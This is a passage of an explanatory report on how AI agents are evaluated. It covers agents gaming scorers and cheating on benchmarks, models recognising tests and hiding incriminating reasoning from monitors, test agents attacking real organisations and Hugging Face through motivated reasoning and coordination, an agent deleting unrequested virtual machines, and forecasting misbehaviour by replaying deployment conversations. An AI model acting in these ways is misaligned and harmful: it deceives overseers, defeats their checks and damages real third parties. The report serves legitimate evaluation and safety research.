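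This evidence comes from very few places. The researchers repeated the audit with lamps in an office and a second home, and in 200 trials found no false clearances for completion, reported state or settled effect. The software there changed a lamp's reported state only after the lamp had confirmed the change, so there was no gap for the audit to find. The cameras at those sites were too slow to judge changes within a second. All the devices were harmless, so the study gives no failure rates for heaters or door locks, where a wrong verdict could hurt somebody.

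### Satisfying the scorer without doing the task

A scorer checks for a sign that normally accompanies success, such as a passing test or a line in a log. If an agent can produce that sign more easily than it can do the work, it may pass without doing the work. It might find the answer in a file that the testers left accessible, change the check itself, or exploit a check that is too weak. In SWE-Lancer, another coding test, the agent could overwrite the test files, and Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% this way without completing any task. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents because, as The Decoder reports, some models had copied the solution from the project's history.

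This inflates robustness scores in particular, because a shortcut often works equally well under easy and hard conditions. Let $p$ be the share of runs in which the agent really does the task, and $h$ the chance that it gets past the scorer by a shortcut when it would otherwise fail. The measured success rate is

$$p+(1-p)h.$$

Suppose faulty tools reduce an agent's real success rate from 80% to 50%. If the agent passes nine out of ten of the remaining runs by using a shortcut, its measured success rate falls only from 98% to 95%. The measured loss is 3 points when the true loss is 30, so the agent looks almost unaffected by the faults.

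How evaluators treat shortcuts can greatly change a test's result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses methods that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

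| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model of this kind. Counting them as failures makes the most sense for a company that wants to give the model real work, because a customer who needs working software gains nothing when the model fools a test. But the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks properly if the shortcut had not been there. METR relied partly on other scores, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that the model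 was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

All three estimates depend on detecting the cheating. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search the records of its own past tests. It found agents that had obtained solutions or exploited the scorer, and people confirmed the cases it reported. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour. If an agent cheats in 1% of runs, a reviewer who reads 50 random runs has about a 60% chance of seeing no cheating.

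Testers can also set tasks that have no honest solution, so any pass must come from a shortcut. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and the more capable models generally cheated more often.

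## Systems that recognise a test, or take reality for one

How far evaluation awareness distorts a test depends on how often the model recognises the test and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

Suppose a model believes it is in a test in a share $r_T$ of test runs, and in a share $r_D$ of the same situations in real use. It misbehaves at a rate $m_T$ when it believes it is in a test and $m_D$ when it believes the situation is real. The test then understates the real rate of misconduct by

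$$(r_T-r_D)(m_D-m_T).$$

For example, suppose a model recognises 60% of tests and mistakes 1% of real situations for tests. If it never misbehaves in situations it classifies as tests, and misbehaves in 10% of those it classifies as real, it will misbehave in 4% of tests but 9.9% of real situations.

The error is zero if the model behaves the same way whatever it believes, however good it is at recognising tests. The error changes sign if the model behaves worse in what it takes for a simulation because it thinks nobody can get hurt. A model can pick out a test when asked, or remark that it might be in one, without making the result wrong. The error comes from a change in behaviour, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

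### Recognition when asked

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of whether models can recognise a test. They asked nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

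*EvalDetectBench* repeats the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, many from newer tests. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues also found two flaws in how researchers had measured this. Needham's group had chosen its questions because they worked well on GPT-4.1, and they underestimated some other models by up to 0.08. The second flaw was that ratings depended partly on which model wrote the transcript. In one experiment, all six models rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in ratings. If the test transcripts come from one model and the real ones from another, the score partly measures how well a model can tell the two writers apart.

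These scores are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what a model notices while it works, because the question reveals what to look for. They are also reliable only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

### Suspicion without prompting

Many of the figures on unprompted suspicion come from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one model, the auditor, simulates the environment for another. The auditor receives a short description of a situation, such as an assistant that discovers wrongdoing at its company. It writes the instructions for the tested model, plays the user and makes up the result whenever that model uses a tool. A third model then reads the transcript and scores it for misconduct and for signs that the tested model suspected a test.

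The auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else, and often does so after the tested model refuses or says it suspects a test. One audit may therefore have several branches, and the suspicion rate depends on whether the tester uses only the last branch, counts suspicion in any branch, or averages across branches.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a modified version of Petri to test whether models working as research assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, the rates were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI couldn't read that model's reasoning. Models that raised the possibility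 often did so once and then carried on as if the work were real.

If a model doesn't mention in its reasoning that it may be in a test, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't suspect one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran 100 simulated security exercises that were really tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Claude Mythos 5 considered this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the share of runs in which the model had noticed during the exercise could be anywhere between 2% and 45%.

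### Cues from the environment and from the task

A model might recognise a test because the tool replies look fake or the task is implausible as real work. Souly and colleagues separated these two cues by simulating ordinary work. They summarised tasks from records of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and had their simulator re-create each one. Because the tasks were the same, any difference between the real and simulated sessions had to come from the environment or the model doing the work.

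Most models could tell a simulated session from a real one less than half the time, and the best did so 62% of the time. They recognised the same simulator much more easily when it ran the sabotage scenarios. The reasons they gave were the unusually sensitive situations and unusually high stakes.

Better imitation of tools and users won't remove cues of this second kind. Souly and colleagues argue that these cues may do little harm, because a real chance to sabotage safety research would look just as suspicious. In that case, $r_D$ in the formula above would be as high as $r_T$, and the error would disappear. This requires such chances to arise in real work in much the same form as in the test. Replaying real conversations avoids many cues of both kinds and brings suspicion close to its rate in real traffic.

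### Making a simulation harder to recognise

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make Petri's audits more realistic. They measured progress with the realism win rate, which Kissane and colleagues at Anthropic had used earlier. The win rate is how often the model under test, given one transcript from an audit and one from real use, ranks the audit as more realistic. The rate would be 50% if the model couldn't tell them apart, but in Kissane's study it was only about 5% for Petri's audits.

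Their first technique, critique refinement, improves each of the auditor's moves before the tested model sees it:

1. The auditor drafts a message or a tool reply.
2. A second copy of the tested model explains what would make the draft look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. The second copy compares the two versions and keeps the more realistic one.

In the fullest version used in the main experiments, four drafts each go through two rounds of this, and the results then compete in a knockout. The other technique, DISH, runs the tested model inside the program it would use in deployment, such as Claude Code. The instructions and tool descriptions are therefore real, but the auditor still makes up what the tools return.

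| Realism win rate | Critique refinement, before and after | DISH, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

The starting rates differ because Ahlqvist and colleagues tested critique refinement on 149 varied scenarios and DISH on 24 coding ones. With so few coding scenarios, DISH's gains were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Combining the techniques on the coding scenarios gave every model its highest rate, but GPT-5.5's was still only 9%.

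Critique refinement more than tripled the win rate for Opus 4.8, yet the model still picked out the audit 93% of the time. It succeeded partly because of the tasks, since the researchers compared audits about misconduct with just 20 real conversations. They therefore also re-created 50 real coding sessions, much as AISI had done. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither technique on its own raised the win rate to 20%. AISI's best model was 62% accurate, which corresponds to a win rate of 38%. The two studies worded their questions differently, but the comparison suggests that newer models recognise the environment itself more easily.

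Voiced suspicion fell much faster than recognition did. In an earlier version of critique refinement, with eleven rounds per move, Opus 4.7's average score for voiced suspicion dropped from 19% of the maximum to under 1%, while the win rate rose only from 3% to 11%. The model could still identify about nine audits in ten when asked, so a tester who relied on its own remarks would have wrongly thought the problem solved.

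### What a more realistic test stops testing

As the auditor's moves became more realistic, its audits drifted further from the behaviour they were supposed to test. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5's audits scored 0.88 for adherence to their instructions before critique refinement and 0.73 after it. The other three models' audits drifted less. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the difference to GPT-5.5's advice to the auditor. GPT-5.5 took the test's purpose into account in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 was the critic instead, GPT-5.5's audits again tested the intended behaviour.

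The misconduct also changed. In the original audits, Sonnet 4.6 often received openly harmful requests and refused them. In the realistic ones, the harm was part of routine work, and the model went along with it more often, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning, so its misconduct score rose. GPT-5.5's score fell because most of its misconduct had been drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took those steps when it had proof of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to turn to, and that combination never arose in the realistic audits.

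Testers therefore can't attribute a change in the misconduct score after such improvements to the model's suspicions alone. GPT-5.5 scored better partly because the test no longer included its hardest question, and Sonnet 4.6 may have scored worse because subtle requests are harder to refuse. Testers can partly guard against this by comparing only the scenarios that still tested what they were meant to test. The gains in realism remained in that comparison.

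### Whether models game their tests

Ahlqvist and colleagues think current models rarely appear to game evaluations. They compared critique refinement with spending the computing budget on longer audits, in which the auditor had 235 moves instead of 30, spread over several branches (typically five to nine). On all three models tested, the worst branch of the long audits contained more misconduct than the refined audits, although it was less realistic. The models were evidently willing to misbehave in tests they could have recognised. The comparison favours the long audits, though, because it uses only their worst branch.

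They also cite an audit of Google's Gemini agents by Lindner and colleagues, which points in the same direction. Measured sabotage fell to almost nothing when the auditors made the environments more realistic and nudged the agents less. If the agents had been hiding a tendency to sabotage, the added realism should have brought out more of it. But reducing the nudges could have lowered the rate on its own, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

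More direct evidence comes from changing the model while keeping the test the same. Researchers look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies recognition of a test, then strengthen or suppress it while the model works. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, several groups have changed safety-relevant behaviour this way, and Anthropic reported such results in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. These results show that recognition can affect behaviour, but not how often it does so in an ordinary test. Suppressing the pattern may also disturb other things in the model.

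Progress in safety is hard to judge when models can recognise tests, because they may behave better only when they suspect one. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 security exercises to measure how often a model tried to deliver harmful code to people outside the exercise, all of whom were simulated. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, while the later Anthropic models Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in 1%, 0.3% and 0%. The later models were also much more likely to suspect a test of alignment, so the researchers say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment.

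The results for GPT-6 Astra raise the opposite doubt, that the model might have been more careful with real people. It attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the tool replies were fabricated. A model that suspects a test of its alignment may behave better than it would in real use, while one that believes its targets are simulated may behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore measure the two kinds of suspicion separately.

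The view that gaming is rare is based on the cases people have noticed. A model that gamed its tests successfully would look well behaved in all of them. Even when testers find that behaviour depends on cues, they may not be able to tell why. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has overfitted to how tests look from one that uses the cues to pursue different aims in different settings, and argues that the two look the same during the test.

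### Real organisations taken for part of the exercise

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found signs in 0.76% of its internal traffic that its models thought they were in a simulation. In 2026, this mistake harmed outsiders during tests that were supposed to be closed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports on the company's review of 141,006 test runs. The tests asked models to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. In six runs, models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had managed to reach two of these organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

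Each incident involved a different model, and the models drew different conclusions about their targets:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of company data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, and it did not stop in any of the four on the grounds that the target was real.
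- Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. It reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and never reconsidered.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application while assuming that it was simulated. It later worked out that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they had no internet access and believed it, "arguably reasonably". The company is encouraged that the newest model stopped, but warns against reading much into three uncontrolled incidents.

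AISI had a similar incident in July, and its findings make a simple mistake a less plausible explanation. During a security test, Mythos 5 tried to plant harmful code in a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the test, and referred to people like this as "personas". To find out whether the model had honestly misunderstood, Järviniemi and colleagues restarted it from just before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the person was real and uninvolved to the model's summary of its earlier work.

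With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16, so correcting its information changed its answers much more than its actions. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that Mythos 5 gave for calling the person simulated, all of which supported carrying on with the task. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, although many real projects use one. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged, as it had done in Anthropic's incident, although Anthropic released the model in June 2026. An honest but careless reasoner should sometimes err towards treating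 the person as real. The researchers call this pattern motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they could not check because they had no access to the training process.

These replays were simulations, so models that described the person as simulated were correct. The gap between the models' answers and their actions is better evidence, although it varied with the question. When the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often attacked despite answering that it would. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, three models showed a clear gap.

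In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test of cyber skills attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. It was the largest incident of the year, and the agents had not mistaken reality for a test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

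The investigators found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, so clearer information about what was real would have done little to stop them. Many had been given impossible tasks by accident and wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without disclosing the removal.

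Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count misconduct as important evidence even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation, because models have also described real people as part of a simulation. They also warn against relying on software that monitors a model's reasoning for signs of harm. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning described the attack as a harmless part of the exercise.

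## Replaying real use to forecast behaviour after release

A company that already runs a chatbot can test its next model on real conversations with the current one, instead of inventing situations. The new model writes the next reply in each conversation, and the company counts how often that reply is unacceptable. Real people wrote the users' messages, so the test contains few of the staged details that let a model recognise other tests. Each kind of request also appears about as often as it does in real use.

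OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests it on four versions of GPT-5, a family of models used in ChatGPT. The method produces a forecast, such as 20 lies about tools in every 100,000 replies, and the company can compare this with the real rate after release.

### From old conversations to a forecast

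The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting that resembles the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze the instructions for the language model that grades the replies. The share of replies that it flags for each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast.
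5. After the release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

For example, a user might ask the old model for a train fare, then for the total for four people. The researchers would keep both questions and the first answer, and have the new model answer the second question. The new model might do the sum with its web browser tool while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this behaviour "calculator hacking", and it first appeared in GPT-5.1.

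Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable but hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all lies, it will do so both before and after release, and a forecast of half the true rate will look accurate.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details. The researchers left out ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats, programmers' traffic and every conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts cover only part of what people do with these models.

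GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as hate or help with a crime. Most of the others are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

### Predicting the direction of change

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a baseline, a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used in its safety reports. These are real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. If the new model fails on more of them than the old one did, the baseline predicts that failures will become more common in real use.

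The difficult prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which makes 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). The simulation's accuracy was 84% when the researchers included the categories that have no difficult prompts.

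The simulation's lead over the difficult prompts comes from five cases, three of them about extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the difficult prompts about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change, which counted as an error each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. But the perfect scores are a real weakness of the difficult prompts, because extremist replies became more than five times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, both close to guessing.

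### Predicting the rate itself

Predicting a rate is harder than predicting a direction. The best evidence on predicting rates comes from GPT-5.4, because the researchers fixed those forecasts before looking at the real rates. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic, registered a new set on 20 April, when the model was already in use, and began looking at the real rates the next day.

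These are some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

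The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but that tripled too, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the correlation between predicted and real rates across 60 forecasts for three releases was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was 1.5-fold, so a real rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. Both figures are less impressive than they seem. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every version, so even a crude forecast will correlate well with reality. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87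 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue, with a median error of about 1.5-fold for both.

The registered statistical test led to the same conclusion. If a behaviour appears $K$ times in $N$ real replies, a forecast $p$ gets the score

$$-\frac1N\big[K\ln p+(N-K)\ln(1-p)\big],$$

and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the previous model's rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The study therefore provides no support for the hypothesis that simulation is the more accurate of the two ($p=0.66$).

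This score gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones. It penalises a forecast of half the true rate 100 times as heavily when that rate is 200 in 100,000 as when it is 2. A couple of categories therefore decided the result. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have been ahead on average, and without lies about tools it would have been much further behind. The researchers had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, a copying error that favoured the simulation, and corrected it after seeing the outcomes. With the error, the simulation had been ahead, but not by a statistically significant margin ($p=0.20$).

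Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than assuming the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold. This comparison favours the simulation, because assuming the old rate means forecasting no change, which is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed. Nobody knows before the release which categories those will be. Still, a developer who assumed the old rates would have had no warning that lies about tools were about to triple.

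The simulation gave better estimates than the difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories ($p=0.047$). The researchers corrected a mistake in the difficult-prompt baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they say the result should not count as confirmation.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real success, which was finding calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1's release. OpenAI could therefore have discovered this behaviour before users did. An audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, but they assume that the audit catches everything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The evidence for that assumption is weak, because the audit's one success was a fairly common behaviour found in hindsight.

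### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people's requests have changed since the old conversations, or because the simulated setting differs from the live product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-5.4 also continue its own conversations. Let $r(X\to Y)$ be the rate at which model $X$ misbehaves when it continues conversations that people had with model $Y$, and let $r(X)$ be its real rate. Then

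$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The left side is the forecast divided by the real rate. The first factor on the right is the effect of using old conversations. The second is the effect of the simulated setting, because the model and the conversations are the same in both rates. The two effects can partly cancel out.

The largest errors came mainly from the setting. With a perfect setting, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the live product's, and say they have since fixed this. The finding is encouraging because OpenAI can change its own software but can't know what future users will ask. It would be less encouraging if people used a new model very differently from its predecessor.

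Rates also varied a good deal while a single model was in use. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. The most recent conversations may therefore give the best forecasts. However, OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, which could explain some of the variation.

### Recognition of replayed conversations

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from real use or from a test. It classified 98.9–100% of runs from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for replayed conversations. The traditional tests included coding and mathematics problems as well as tests for deception, and the model mostly recognised them by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". In most of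 the real conversations that it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for thoughts about possibly being graded or monitored. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of traditional test runs, depending on the group of tests. The rate in replayed conversations was again close to the rate in real ones.

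A model's suspicion that it is being tested should therefore distort the forecasts very little. But in this experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from the old model, and a new model might detect that it did not write them.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

A chatbot's reply is mostly text, but a coding agent may issue hundreds of commands, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model loose on the live systems could cause the very damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model make up the results, as ToolEmu does, and gave it four aids:

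- The record of the original run lets the simulator return the same result when the new model repeats a command, including failures such as a service being down.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a container, lets the simulator run many commands for real.
- A database of commands and results from other conversations contains examples of what real results look like.
- Read-only access to network services lets the simulator find out what a request would have returned, without changing anything.

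The study used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 repeated the final stage in simulation. Another copy of GPT-5.4 read the shared opening with both endings and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had no aids and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four. Random guessing would give 50%.

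A result near 50% can mean that the simulation is very good or that the judge is poor. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was both the agent and the judge, and it mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 42% of cases. Either the newer judge was better or the newer agent was harder to simulate. Comparing the rates of misbehaviour in the simulation and in real use is a more useful check. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own work in the simulator, OpenAI found that the rates matched "just about, within error bars".

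The aids also depend on unusually complete records, and the researchers used only tasks for which they had the full code. The record of the original run helps least when the new model acts differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs to predict its behaviour.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has since published forecasts with its new models. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent inside the company, would take more actions than GPT-5.5 that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. When OpenAI monitored the model's real work, it found an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had allowed the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. Some of the replayed conversations came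 from staff who were already using an early version of the model, so OpenAI did not base this forecast on the model's predecessor alone.

For ChatGPT, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with both models and compared the two simulations, so any error that affects both simulations equally cancels out. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It treated a change as real if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. With about 20 categories, up to two false alarms would be normal, and OpenAI did not correct for this.

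The simulated setting seems to have improved. When GPT-5.5 continued its own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for deception and similar conduct, though some of the latter errors were too large to be due to chance. But the improvements also prevented the method's final step, which is to compare the forecasts with real rates after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts when the model came out in April, but by July OpenAI said it had changed its procedure too much for a fair comparison.

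### A public version built on WildChat

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to the release of their conversations in return for free access to older OpenAI models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five newer OpenAI models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT.

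The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about three, and 95% were within a factor of 11. Williams and colleagues compared WildChat directly with recent private conversations for three of the models, and the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with the private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying WildChat also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in ChatGPT, although the WildChat users had never used a model that did this.

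Forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for six categories that mostly concern tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times those in the other categories. They also report an average error of 3.6-fold across all eight categories of misaligned conduct, which include these six, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. However, the forecasts for these six were also significantly worse on a second measure, which allows for chance in rare events. This is probably because most of the sampled conversations are short. About two-thirds have no more than two messages from the user, and 3% contain only a greeting.

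Outsiders also can't normally read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid that reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned conduct rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, since a grader can hardly tell that an answer leaves out uncertainty without knowing what the model was uncertain about.

Anyone can use WildChat, so it also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulated audits. The two methods ranked these 11 models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97 and 53 of 55 pairs in the same order.

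The agreement is surprising because Petri's audits are about deception and sabotage, while WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Models that behave well in ordinary conversations may also behave well when much is at stake, which would make WildChat an easy way to gauge serious risks. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case neither ranking is much use for judging serious risks. Release dates could also explain part of the agreement if newer models generally do better on both.

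The judge came from OpenAI and may have favoured that company's models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking with OpenAI's o3 as the judge and got almost the same order, but a judge from another company would have been a better check.

### What replay leaves out

Replay measures common misbehaviour much better than rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. Importance sampling could lower that limit, but only for failures that some recorded conversation can trigger.

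Old conversations also contain only what people asked of old models. If a new model can manage a bank account, old conversations won't include requests to do that, however many are sampled. The method's success with four similar versions of GPT-5 is no evidence that it would work after such a change.

The method also tests only a single reply. In real use, the user responds and the conversation continues, so a model that gives in only after long pressure, or slowly encourages a delusion, may look better in the test than it is. Some of the replayed conversations are long, but the old model wrote the assistant's earlier replies in them. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, though they describe those experiments as preliminary.

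For many kinds of deception, the grader relies on the model's reasoning for evidence of intent, and that evidence is getting weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the drop could therefore come from misbehaviour that the grader missed. Tomek Korbak, who worked on deployment simulation, is "deeply worried" by this trend, according to Transformer, a publication about AI.

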